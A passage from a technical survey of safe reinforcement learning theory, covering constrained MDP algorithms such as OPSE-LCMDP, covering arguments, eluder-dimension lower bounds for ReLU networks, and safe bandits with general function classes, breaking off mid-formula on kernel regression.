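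Once the transitions are fixed, expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the *occupancy measure*, the list of probabilities that the vehicle is in state s and takes action a at step h. The learner can therefore solve a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost fits the budget. The program's size grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps, which is 25,000 for the warehouse grid. If the two position coordinates, the heading and the speed each take 100 values, there are 100 million states and the program has 25 billion variables.

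The surcharge becomes a problem long before that. For the small grid, a million drives and δ = 0.05, Z is about 34. Even if the vehicle drove its fallback every time and always passed through the same states, the surcharge after a million drives would be about 29 per step, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. With a budget of 0.1 and a fallback cost of 0.04, the algorithm would stay with the fallback for about four quadrillion drives. Its guarantee of zero violation would hold throughout, but the vehicle would not improve.

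### Using the fallback only while its cost is uncertain

A linear model can remove the dependence on the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues first worked out their argument for a linear bandit, where each round is one decision and the limit applies to the policy's average cost in each round. Replacing their utility and threshold with costs and a budget b only flips the signs.

As before, the learner fits the costs by ridge regression, and an ellipsoid around the estimate gives each action an error band β times its width. For a policy π, let w(π) be the average width of the actions it draws. The pessimistic cost of π is its estimated cost plus βw(π). The projection that kept SLUCB-QVI's safe set from being empty does not carry over to whole policies, so the bandit algorithm, OPLB-SP, uses a simpler rule:

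- If βw(fallback) is greater than ξ/2, play the fallback.
- Otherwise, among all policies with pessimistic cost at most b, play the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Kitamura and colleagues had to prove that the second step always has a policy to choose from, and that the choice is good enough. Both proofs use a mixture that plays the best safe policy π⋆ with probability α and the fallback otherwise. Its true cost and its width are the weighted averages of those of the two policies. The pessimistic cost of a policy exceeds its true cost by at most 2βw, because the estimate may already be one band too high before the learner adds another. The mixture therefore passes the test whenever

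α ≤ (ξ − 2βw₀) / (ξ − 2βw₀ + 2βw⋆),

where w₀ is the width of the fallback and w⋆ that of π⋆.

For example, if the budget is 0.1 and the fallback cost is 0.04, then ξ = 0.06. If 2βw is 0.02 for the fallback and 0.36 for the best policy, α can be 0.04/0.40 = 0.1. The mixture's pessimistic cost is then at most 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.1, which is exactly the budget. The learner cannot compute this mixture because it doesn't know π⋆, but the mixture only has to exist.

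The mixture's reward may be much lower than that of π⋆, so the learner has to enlarge its reward bonus, as SLUCB-QVI did with the factor κ. Here the factor is 1 + 2B/ξ, where B bounds the length of the unknown weight vectors. With this bonus, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of π⋆, and the learner picks a policy whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the mixture's. The argument resembles the one for single actions, but it does not need star-convexity because any two policies can be mixed.

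The learner must also stop using the fallback at some point, or its regret would grow in proportion to K. Each fallback round has a squared width above ξ²/(4β²). By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared widths of all rounds together add up to at most 8d log(2K/δ) with high probability. Dividing the total by the minimum gives

number of fallback rounds ≤ 32 d β² log(2K/δ) / ξ².

Since β² itself contains a logarithm of K, the bound grows roughly like the square of log K, far more slowly than K.

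### From one decision to a whole drive

OPSE-LCMDP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Softmax Exploration for Linear CMDP) extends the argument to episodes of H steps in a linear MDP. To mix two policies, the vehicle can pick one at random, with set probabilities, at the start of the drive and follow it to the end. The expected cost and reward are then still weighted averages of those of the two policies. Computing a policy for the vehicle to follow is harder than mixing two.

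For a given policy, the learner works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost. It also computes a third value, which adds up extra bonuses along the drive and replaces the enlarged reward bonus of the bandit. The learner clips the estimates for the remaining steps to a range of possible values. For example, the cost of the last ten steps cannot be below 0 or above 10. Without clipping, an absurd estimate at one step would spread to all earlier ones. But a clipped value is no longer a sum of fixed amounts weighted by an occupancy measure. This rules out the linear program, which would be too large anyway, and the standard Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty and relies on the same linearity.

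Instead of searching through all policies, OPSE-LCMDP restricts itself to a family with one adjustable number, λ. Its *composite softmax policy* chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp( [ Q_bonus(s, a) + Q_reward(s, a) − λ Q_cost(s, a) ] / κ ).

Here κ is a small temperature, unrelated to the κ of SLUCB-QVI, and λ is the penalty weight on pessimistic cost. Suppose the vehicle has one decision remaining. Going left has a combined reward and bonus of 5 and a pessimistic cost of 0.3, while going right has a combined reward and bonus of 3 and a pessimistic cost of 0.05. With κ = 1 and λ = 0, the vehicle goes left 88% of the time, and its average pessimistic cost is 0.27. If λ rises to 16, it goes left 12% of the time, and the average falls to 0.08.

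Before every drive, the algorithm sets λ as follows:

1. It tries the largest allowed λ. If the pessimistic cost still exceeds the budget, the vehicle drives the fallback.
2. Otherwise it tries λ = 0. If the pessimistic cost fits the budget, the vehicle drives that policy.
3. Otherwise it bisects. It tests the midpoint between a value of λ that fails and one that passes, replaces one of the two accordingly, and repeats. At the end the vehicle drives the policy with the passing value.

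In the example, the budget is 0.1 and the largest λ is 16. The search tests 8 and 12, which fail, then 14, which passes with a cost of 0.096. Further steps converge to about 13.5.

The vehicle only uses the fallback policy or policies that have passed the pessimistic test. If the error bands hold, there are therefore no violations, regardless of the path the search took. The bands must hold for all K episodes simultaneously with high probability.

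Showing that the algorithm eventually stops using the fallback took more work. Raising λ would never raise the cost if the learner knew all values exactly, but it might with estimated values, because the regression can predict a negative average for a function that is positive everywhere. Kitamura and colleagues therefore bound each estimate above and below by true values for slightly altered costs. They show that at the largest λ every value between these bounds satisfies the budget, provided that the sum of the widths along the fallback's route is small enough. The first step of the search therefore sends the vehicle back to its fallback only while the fallback's own cost is uncertain, as in the bandit, although the algorithm never tests this condition directly.

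Bisection must also end with a pessimistic cost close to the budget, since unused budget can mean lost reward. The proof's bound on how fast this cost can change with λ is very large, of order (KH)^H, but each test halves the interval, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the bound. For 50 steps and a million drives, that is about 1,300 tests per drive with constants set to one. Double-precision numbers can't distinguish the ends of the interval after about 50 halvings, so following the theorem exactly would require extended-precision arithmetic.

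### Covering a class of functions

The error bands must hold for value functions that the learner computed from the same data. The original regret proof for SLUCB-QVI failed because of this difficulty. In OPSE-LCMDP, it also affects the safety proof, because the pessimistic cost of an episode includes estimated future costs.

A *covering argument* solves the problem with a finite set of N functions, called a net, chosen so that every function the learner could compute lies within a small distance ε of a member. Applying the bound for fixed functions to each member with failure probability δ/N makes all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A small allowance for the distance between the learner's function and the nearest member then extends the bound to the learner's function. The resulting error band grows with the square root of log N.

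The parameters of each estimated action-value function in a linear MDP are d regression weights and a d × d matrix that determines the widths, regardless of the number of states. Log N is therefore of order d², up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, 50 steps, a million episodes and ε = 1/K, log N is roughly 5,000 for the cost estimates alone, and its square root is about 70. But β is of order dH for any number of states.

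The net also has to cover the policies, since the value of a state averages over the policy's choice of action. The policy is a softmax because, if the learner always took the action with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores could switch the action and make the predicted cost jump. With a softmax, changing every score by at most x changes the action probabilities by at most 8x/κ in total, so a fine enough net for the scores is also a net for the policies. A smaller κ requires a finer net, but log N grows only logarithmically in 1/κ. Kitamura and colleagues can therefore shrink κ in proportion to 1/√K, which keeps the reward lost to random actions at order √K.

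### What safety in every episode costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, OPSE-LCMDP uses only safe policies and has regret of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, plus smaller terms. Kitamura and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm for linear CMDPs with both zero episode-wise violation and sublinear regret. They compare it with an earlier algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, which also searches for λ in each episode but uses optimistic cost estimates. The earlier algorithm therefore allows a total violation of order √K, and its computation grows like K^H, which is 10³⁰⁰ for a million drives of 50 steps. Kitamura and colleagues also list a sharper bound for small state spaces by Yu and colleagues, and a lower bound for bandits by Pacchiano and colleagues.

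| Result | Setting | Safety while learning | Computing cost | Leading regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | finite states | every episode | grows with S | √(S³AH⁶K)/ξ |
| Yu and colleagues | finite states | every episode | grows with S | √(S²AH⁵K)/ξ |
| Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff | linear | total violation of order √K | K^H | √(d³H⁴K) |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | linear | every step | polynomial | √(d³H⁴K)/ξ |
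| OPSE-LCMDP, Kitamura and colleagues | linear | every episode | polynomial, independent of S | √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ |
| Lower bound, Pacchiano and colleagues | bandit | every round | – | at least max(√(AK), 1/ξ²) |

The table omits constants and logarithms. The regret bound of OPSE-LCMDP is dH²/ξ times that of Ghosh and colleagues, a factor of 50,000 for ten features, 50 steps and a margin of 0.5. With constants set to one, the bound of Ghosh and colleagues drops below the largest possible regret, HK, after 2.5 million drives, and that of OPSE-LCMDP after about six quadrillion. Nobody knows how much of this gap safety makes unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues warn that bounds under different safety requirements are not directly comparable, and they have no lower bound for their own setting.

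Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, because the lower bound for bandits rules out regret below order 1/ξ² once the run is long enough. The factor 1/ξ in front of √K is probably unavoidable too. Kitamura and colleagues list it as an open question, but they do not cite *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, whose lower bound contains it. The two problems used to prove that bound have a single state, so they are also linear. For per-step limits, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives a lower bound indicating that regret must also depend on the safety parameters.

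Other researchers accept some violation and try to limit it. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends its method to bound a total violation in which safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. The extended algorithm updates its penalty for violations using only the positive part of each estimated violation, so a cautious episode no longer lowers the penalty. The bound covers only the total and does not guarantee that every episode is safe.

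OPSE-LCMDP handles only one constraint, because with several constraints λ becomes a vector and bisection no longer works. Every drive has to begin in the same state, because the proof measures the fallback's uncertainty from that state. For simplicity, Kitamura and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs and only has to learn the transitions.

### The size of the constants

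The bound on fallback rounds in the bandit version has explicit constants, so it is possible to put numbers in. Take ten features, a margin of 0.5, B = 1, noise with standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05. For a million rounds, the paper's formula β = B + R√(d log(4K/δ)) gives 14.5, and the bound is

32 × 10 × 14.5² × 17.5 / 0.25 ≈ 4.7 million.

The theorem thus allows the learner to play its fallback in all million rounds. The bound on fallback rounds is smaller than the length of the run only for runs longer than about 5.6 million rounds. For a billion rounds, it is about 8.9 million, or 0.9% of the run. The regret bound is also uninformative for a million rounds, since it is about 14 million and the regret cannot exceed 2 million.

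Most of this looseness comes from the proof. If the fallback is a single action, playing it n times reduces its squared width to at most 1/(n + 1), and under the rule the learner stops playing it once the squared width is below ξ²/(4β²), here about 1/3,360. So the learner plays the fallback at most about 3,360 times, roughly 1/1,400 of the number the theorem allows. The general proof bounds the number of fallback plays using all the uncertainty that exploring in ten directions could remove, although a single action explores only one.

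For whole episodes, the bound becomes 64dH²β² log(2KH/δ)/ξ², with β of order dH. With the same features, margin and δ, a million drives of 50 steps each, and β set to exactly dH, the bound allows about 34 trillion fallback drives.

In experiments, OPSE-LCMDP stopped using its fallback much sooner, after roughly 10,000 episodes, and never violated its constraint, while the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues kept violating it. Kitamura and colleagues tested OPSE-LCMDP on random problems with 5 states, on a media-streaming task in which a base station chooses between a fast and a slow service, and on random linear problems with 100 states and 5 features. They used 4-step episodes and averaged the results over 10 runs. They could not run DOPE, a method based on linear programming, on the 100-state problems because its matrices would have had at least 10 billion entries.

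However, the researchers chose the band multipliers by hand. For the first two tasks, they set β for the costs to 1 and 2, but the theorem requires a value of order dH, which is at least 20 in both tasks. The theorem does not guarantee safety with such narrow bands, so the absence of violations in these runs is an empirical result.

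## Why the linear proofs do not carry over to neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer predicts the cost of an input x, such as the vehicle's state and action together, as

c(x) = Σ v_j relu(⟨u_j, x⟩ + b_j),

where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term is a *ReLU unit*, which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. If the designer fixed the inner weights u_j and b_j and trained only the outer weights v_j, the outputs of the units would be ordinary features, and the linear proofs would apply. Normal training changes all the weights together, and several steps of the proofs then fail.

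### Training changes the features and may miss the best fit

After 99 plays of the safe action (1, 0), the untried action (0.8, 0.6) had a width of 0.61 and a highest plausible cost of 1.31, above the limit of 0.5. Suppose these vectors are the outputs of two hidden units, and further training on the same 99 readings moves the second vector to (0.99, 0.14). The width drops to 0.17 and the highest plausible cost to 0.44, so the learner now certifies the action without any new information about it.

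The noise bound in the linear proof holds because the learner knows each feature vector before it sees the matching cost reading. A network recomputes every feature vector from all the readings, so the bound no longer holds. The elliptical potential lemma also fails, because it requires the determinant of Λ to grow with every play. When the features change, the determinant can fall, and confidence widths that had shrunk can grow again.

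The linear estimate has a closed form, while a network's weights come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Gradient descent can fail even for a network with a single weight, c(x) = relu(wx), and one reading, a cost of 1 at x = 1. The weight w = 1 fits perfectly, but if training starts at w = −0.5, the weight never changes, because relu is flat there and the gradient is zero. Large networks rarely fail so completely, but a proof needs a known bound on how far the trained network is from the true cost on past data.

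Theorems for general function classes usually assume a bound on the regression error. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) assumes a regression routine whose total squared error on past inputs stays within a known bound with a stated probability. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) assumes a similar bound on the error of predictions that the routine makes before each observation arrives. No theorem gives such a bound for a network trained by gradient descent, except in special cases such as extremely wide networks.

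### Confidence sets without an ellipsoid

A confidence set does not have to be an ellipsoid. For any class F of cost functions, the learner can keep all the functions that nearly agree with the best fit ĉ on past inputs:

F_t = { c in F : Σ (c(x_s) − ĉ(x_s))² ≤ ρ }.

For a finite class F, *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses the radius ρ = 8κ² log(|F|/δ), where κ bounds the noise. If F_t replaces the ellipsoid, the safety half of the linear argument holds for any function class, including deep networks, as long as F_t contains the true cost function and the learner can compute F_t.

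For a linear model, the highest plausible cost has a simple formula. For a network, the learner has to search all the weights that fit the data for those that predict the highest cost. This search has many local maxima, and the weights it must cover are scattered. Renumbering the hidden units does not change the function, so ten units allow 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent settings of the weights. If the search stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates the highest plausible cost, and the learner may certify an unsafe action.

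The other half of the linear proof is that the safe set grows, because data from safe actions narrow the error bands of untried ones. Whether this also happens for neural networks depends on the function class, and the eluder dimension measures how well data from tried actions constrain predictions for untried ones.

### When the true function lies outside the class

The argument above assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true function belongs to F. *Misspecification* is the error that remains when it does not. For linear regression its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the true cost of every action differs from a linear function by at most ζ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these deviations can shift the estimated cost of an action with width w by up to ζ√t·w after t plays, so a valid error band is

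(β + ζ√t) w + ζ.

In the example with 799 plays, the action (0.8, 0.6) had a width w of 0.16 and a highest plausible cost of 0.43. With ζ = 0.02, the highest plausible cost rises to 0.54, and the learner may no longer take the action. More data do not remove the extra term. Even if the vehicle played only that action, w would fall like 1/√t, so the extra term would settle at 2ζ. If the plays are spread evenly over d directions, the extra term is about ζ(√d + 1), or 0.11 for ζ = 0.01 and 100 features.

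Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm LSVI-UCB still works in environments that are only approximately linear, but its regret bound then gains a term proportional to ζ and to the number of decisions. This may be acceptable for rewards, because the learner ends up with a slightly worse policy. Safety is more demanding, because the learner must know ζ to widen the band correctly, and ζ is a maximum over all actions, including those the learner has never tried. Small errors also add up over an episode. At 0.002 per step, they reach 0.1 over a drive of 50 steps, which is the vehicle's whole budget.

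Work on learned value functions often measures misspecification as an average instead. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) defines the approximation error of its value estimates as the mean squared error over the states a policy visits, for the policy where that error is largest. It also relies on earlier work indicating that a second error, caused by the limits of the policy class, is very small for rich neural networks. Such averages suit a result about average performance, but they cannot show that a particular action is safe, because a mean squared error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 1 in one visited state out of 10,000.

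### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the *eluder dimension* in 2013 to measure how long a function class can keep surprising a learner. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a variant that is never larger than the original. Let f⋆ be the true function and ε the accuracy that matters. The variant asks for the longest sequence of inputs x₁, …, x_m such that, for every i, the class contains a function f_i with

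Σ_{j<i} ( f_i(x_j) − f⋆(x_j) )² ≤ ε² and | f_i(x_i) − f⋆(x_i) | > ε.

Each f_i fits all the earlier inputs but is wrong by more than ε at the next one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all choices of f⋆ and all accuracies at or above ε.

For example, let the cost be θx, where x is the vehicle's speed between 0 and 1 and θ is an unknown weight between −1 and 1. Suppose that θ is really 0, so that every reading is 0, and let ε = 0.1. The vehicle can then be surprised eight times:

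| Test | Speed x | Largest weight that fits the earlier readings | Cost it predicts at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.000 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.909 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.614 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.425 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.297 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.209 | 0.1004 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.148 | 0.1004 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

After the eighth test, every weight that still fits predicts a cost of at most 0.073 at full speed, so a ninth surprise is impossible. The sequence is short because each squared speed must exceed the sum of all the earlier squares, so the sum more than doubles with every test. The number of tests therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

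For linear functions of d features with weight vectors of length at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d log(R/ε), and Li and colleagues include a proof that this order cannot be improved. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) gives bounds for quadratic functions and for *generalised linear* functions, which pass the output of a linear function through a fixed increasing curve whose slope stays above some positive constant. Li and colleagues' bound for generalised linear functions grows with the square of the ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest, so it becomes infinite for relu, whose slope is zero on one side.

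By contrast, consider a class in which at most one of six actions has cost 1 and the others have cost 0. After a learner observes cost 0 for five of the actions, the sixth may still have cost 1. In this class, data about one action provide almost no information about the others, and the eluder dimension grows with the number of actions.

Regret bounds for general function classes use the eluder dimension in place of the number of features. *Bellman rank* (2017), a related measure for reinforcement learning, depends on both the environment and the function class, whereas the eluder dimension depends only on the class. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) combines the two in a measure that is small whenever either of them is. As *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) points out, this measure does not cover methods that learn a model of the dynamics. The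 earlier theorems that paper surveys bound either regret or the number of samples, not the cost incurred while learning. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) extended a method for deterministic environments from linear action values to classes with a bounded eluder dimension.

### A single ReLU unit

Networks do not belong to these well-behaved classes. Consider a single ReLU unit with d inputs, where the input vector has length at most 1 and the weights, including the offset b, have length at most R. Li and colleagues prove that its eluder dimension is at least

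(R/4ε)^(d/2)

for every ε below R/4. For R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 20, this is 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. The corresponding expression for linear functions, d log(R/ε), is about 92.

The proof is geometric. Take a direction u, a vector of length 1, and the unit

f_u(x) = ½ relu(⟨u, x⟩ − 0.98).

Its output is 0.01 at x = u and zero at every direction more than about 11.5 degrees away. On a circle, 31 directions fit with at least this angle between neighbours. In d dimensions, a standard packing argument shows that at least 5^d such directions fit, which for d = 20 gives the 9.5 × 10¹³ above. Each direction has its own unit, which is active there and zero at all the others. If the true cost is zero everywhere, the learner can test all but one of these directions, observe zero each time, and still be unable to rule out a cost of 0.01 at the last one.

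The bound depends only on the ratio of R to ε, so it also holds for costs much larger than 0.01 if R grows in proportion. With weights of length up to 50, the same construction gives spikes of height 0.5. Added to a base cost of 0.1, each spike raises the cost to 0.6, which exceeds the vehicle's limit of 0.5.

In the linear example, 799 plays of gentle actions certified an untried sharp turn because the same two weights determined the cost of both. In a neural network, a ReLU unit can be exactly zero on all the gentle actions and active at the sharp turn. The gentle actions then provide no information about the turn, no matter how often the vehicle repeats them. The pessimistic safe set remains safe, but it might not grow.

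The learner can still make some progress if actions vary continuously, because a unit's output changes by at most R times the distance between two inputs. From an action with a known cost of 0.1, the vehicle can certify every action within a distance of 0.4/50 = 0.008. Ignoring noise, it could cross a distance of 1 in 125 such steps, provided that the costs along the way stay low. But it would need information about where to go, because covering the whole 20-dimensional unit ball with steps of this size takes at least 125²⁰, or about 10⁴², tests. The bound on the slope is larger in deeper networks because the bounds for each layer multiply. Five layers that each stretch distances up to threefold allow a slope of 243.

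A slightly misspecified linear model has a similar weakness. In 10,000 dimensions there are at least 7 × 10¹⁰ directions whose pairwise inner products all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A cost of 1 at one of these directions and 0 at the rest differs from a linear function by at most 0.1. If the learner must allow for errors of that size, it cannot rule out a cost of 1 at one direction by observing a cost of 0 at any number of the others.

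### Finding the best action with a small network

The eluder dimension measures how many times in a row a new input can have a value that earlier observations did not determine, but a large eluder dimension does not by itself prove that learning is slow. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves a direct lower bound for a noiseless bandit problem in which the reward is the output of a single ReLU unit. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) trials to find an action whose reward is within ε of the best, where d is the dimension of the action. For ε = 0.1 and d = 20, that is 10¹⁸ trials with the constant set to one. In the hard cases, the reward is zero outside one tiny region, so most trials show only that the best action is elsewhere.

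A bandit is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, so the difficulty carries over to problems with many steps. The difficulty comes from a lack of information, so an algorithm with unlimited computing time would need just as many trials.

Dong and colleagues also show that optimism can fail even when the true reward is linear, if the learner allows for any two-layer network with d hidden units. An optimistic learner keeps trying actions at which some network consistent with the data predicts a spike in reward. Each trial rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible spikes, so the learner needs exponentially many trials. SLUCB-QVI and OPSE-LCMDP both explore by being optimistic about rewards, so replacing their linear models with networks could make them explore for an impractically long time, even in a linear environment.

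As an alternative, Dong and colleagues propose an algorithm named ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner), which aims only for a *local maximum*, an action that no small change improves much. In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits a model to past data, matching the rewards as well as their first and second derivatives in random directions.
2. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, averaged over the models that the fitting routine considers.
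3. It estimates the true derivatives from the rewards of slightly altered actions, and adds them to the data.

If the current action is not close to a local maximum of the true reward, an accurate model can be used to find a better next action. For two-layer networks, the reward lost over T rounds relative to the worst approximate local maximum is at most of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε is the tolerance on the slope. This bound depends on the dimension of the action only through logarithms. With the constants set to one and ε = 0.1, it drops below the trivial value T after 100 million rounds. A reinforcement learning version covers deterministic dynamics with random policies, under smoothness assumptions.

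When a network's outer weights are all negative and its activation is convex and increasing, every local maximum is also the best action overall. For these networks, Dong and colleagues obtain a bound of order T^(7/8) on ordinary regret.

None of these guarantees involves a cost limit, and adding one would be difficult. ViOlin's model has to be accurate, on average, at the actions the algorithm takes. Dong and colleagues note that the fitting routine need not predict well at points it never observes, which is why they can avoid the eluder dimension. But a safe learner needs those predictions, because it must know the cost of an action before taking it. Estimating derivatives also requires trying altered actions, some of which may be unsafe.

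### Worst cases and efficient learning

These lower bounds describe the worst function in a class, so realistic cost functions may not behave as badly. A shelf does not produce a narrow spike in the cost over a 20-dimensional space, and a cost for being near an obstacle gives a warning before contact. A class can also be highly nonlinear and still have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which multiply together some of d inputs that are each 1 or −1. Their eluder dimension is at most d, although expressing them as generalised linear functions requires at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features. For d = 20, the eluder dimension is at most 20, while the linear form needs at least 1,023 features.

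The choice of activation makes less difference than one might hope. Dong and colleagues note that their hard cases disappear for a single unit whose activation is strictly increasing. One such activation is the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope a instead of zero on the negative side. But two leaky units can reproduce an ordinary one, since

leaky(z) + a·leaky(−z) = (1 − a²) relu(z),

so the exponential lower bound on the eluder dimension returns as soon as the network has a second layer.

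A more general reply is that a large eluder dimension rules out only one method of proof, and others may succeed. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several works noting that guarantees based on the eluder dimension can be too loose. Suppose a vehicle has a million speed settings, and its cost is 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 at or above it. The eluder dimension is a million, because after any number of safe readings the next higher speed may still be dangerous. Yet binary search finds the threshold in 20 tests.

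Binary search is unsafe in this example because it starts at the middle speed, which may cause a collision. A learner that must avoid collisions can only move upwards from speeds it knows to be safe, but no reading at those speeds can establish that the next speed is safe. The vehicle can therefore never go beyond the speeds it already knows to be safe, even though this class would be easy to learn without a safety limit.

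Efficient learning is also possible for certain neural networks. In *Going Beyond Linear RL*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) study action-value functions that are two-layer networks with ReLU or polynomial activations. Their first algorithm is efficient in both samples and computation, but it requires a *generative model*, a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state. It also requires *completeness*, which roughly means that if a network in the class describes the values one step ahead, another network in the class describes the values now. Their second result needs only realizability, but it assumes deterministic dynamics. The number of samples it requires grows linearly with the algebraic dimension of the class, roughly its number of free parameters. For example, a cubic curve has four coefficients, so exact values at four different points determine it everywhere,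 including far from the data.

Neither result includes safety during learning. The first even relies on a simulator in which the learner can query any state, including dangerous ones.

### Safe learning with general function classes

A few results guarantee safety in every round for general function classes, but they concern bandits and related problems in which each round is a single decision.

In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) extend their linear analysis to nonlinear rewards and costs. Hu and colleagues restate the regret bound as order √(T·D) + D, where D combines the eluder dimensions of the two classes. If the ReLU unit above is a possible cost function, D is at least 9.5 × 10¹³, so the bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than 9.5 × 10¹³ rounds.

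A small eluder dimension would not be enough either. Sridharan and Yoo give the example of a linear constraint whose only known safe action is the zero vector. The constraint function equals 0 there whatever the weights are, so playing that action provides no information. The learner can never certify any other action as safe, even though the eluder dimension is only of order d log(1/ε).

The algorithm keeps one set of actions that may be safe and a smaller set of actions known to be safe. A standard learning routine proposes an action from the larger set, and the algorithm maps it to one in the smaller set. The regret depends on the eluder dimension and on how much reward this mapping loses for each unit of information it gains. For linear constraints, the mapping shrinks the proposed action towards zero until it is known to be safe. If the known safe set is a ball around zero, this gives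 regret of order √T.

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a limit that applies to all algorithms. Suppose a learner starts with a set of safe actions, and even perfect knowledge of their costs would not prove that any other action is safe. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by g, then a learner that must be safe in every round has regret of at least g·T.

This theorem applies directly to ReLU units. Suppose the vehicle can choose a fallback or any of many separate directions, and each direction has its own unit that predicts a dangerous spike there and zero elsewhere, including at the fallback. Knowing the fallback's cost exactly rules out none of the spikes, so the vehicle must use its fallback forever, even if every direction is in fact safe. For a finite set of actions like this one, no better proof can remove the obstacle. The difficulty largely disappears if violations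 only have to stay small in total, and Sridharan and Yoo bound that total with the eluder dimension alone.

Hu and colleagues remove the eluder dimension from the regret bound. Their algorithm, CS-UCCB, starts with an action a₀ whose cost is known. With high probability, it keeps the expected cost of every randomised decision within the limit from the first round, although an individual action drawn from that decision may exceed it. For finitely many actions, regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, provided that the regression budget and the logarithms of the covering numbers of both classes grow slowly. The cost class must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible cost functions is another possible cost function.

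The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not allow a general neural model of costs, because it requires the cost class to be convex. They prove that under their conditions the eluder dimension of this class grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε). The lower bound on the eluder dimension of ReLU units grows as a power of 1/ε, which is eventually larger, so a class that satisfies the conditions cannot contain all ReLU units with bounded weights. The reward class does not have to be convex, and neural networks with a fixed number of bounded weights have slowly growing covering numbers. The theorem therefore allows a neural model of rewards if the regression routine meets its budget.

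Dragazis and Pacchiano tighten the safety requirement itself. They want the cost that actually occurs in a round, not just its expected value, to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Their setting resembles choosing a dose. The context X (a patient's test results, for instance) determines an unknown cost c(X), and the learner picks an action α between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the cost and its noise by a known increasing function g(α). The learner can then use the largest dose that satisfies

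g(α) · ( highest plausible c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ.

Since a dose of zero has zero cost, the learner does not need to know any other safe action in advance. The safe set can also grow more easily than in most problems, because dividing the observed cost by g(α) gives c(X) plus noise of the same size for every positive dose. A small, safe dose is therefore as informative as a large one. This would not be true if the sensor had a fixed amount of noise.

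The theorem covers general function classes and gives regret of order √(D_r ρ_r T) + √(D_c ρ_c T)/τ. Here D_r and D_c are the eluder dimensions for rewards and costs, and ρ_r and ρ_c are the radii of the corresponding confidence sets. For the ReLU class above, with τ = 0.5 and ρ_c and the constants set to one, the cost term alone exceeds T until T reaches about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

The experiments used the linear version of the algorithm. On synthetic data, 0.02% of its rounds exceeded the limit, compared with 13% to 24% for a baseline that controlled only the expected cost. A second experiment used recordings of ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the action and temperature as the cost. The language model Gemma turned the five previous time steps into 2,048 fixed features. To satisfy the realizability assumption, Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the data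 and treated it as the truth when they tested the algorithm on the rest. The test therefore cannot show how the algorithm would perform if the battery's real temperature were not linear in those features.

All four works treat each decision separately, so none covers a drive in which one action changes the states that follow. Kitamura and colleagues say that little theory exists for constrained Markov decision processes with function approximation. Sridharan and Yoo list reinforcement learning as an extension for future work.

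## Networks treated as kernels or as fixed features

The proofs for linear models need features that stay fixed during training, and a neural network can meet this requirement in two ways. A very wide network whose weights barely move behaves like a linear model with an enormous number of fixed features, which a kernel can handle without listing them. Alternatively, the designer can freeze the hidden layers and train only the output weights. In both cases the proofs for linear models apply, but only for cost functions that the fixed features can describe.

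### Regression with a kernel

A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Every valid kernel equals an inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ for some feature vectors φ, which may have infinitely many entries. Ridge regression can work with these inner products alone. Let z be the list of cost readings, K the matrix of similarities between the past inputs, and k(x) the list of similarities between a new input x and the past ones. The estimate μ and its standard deviation σ are then

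μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ z,

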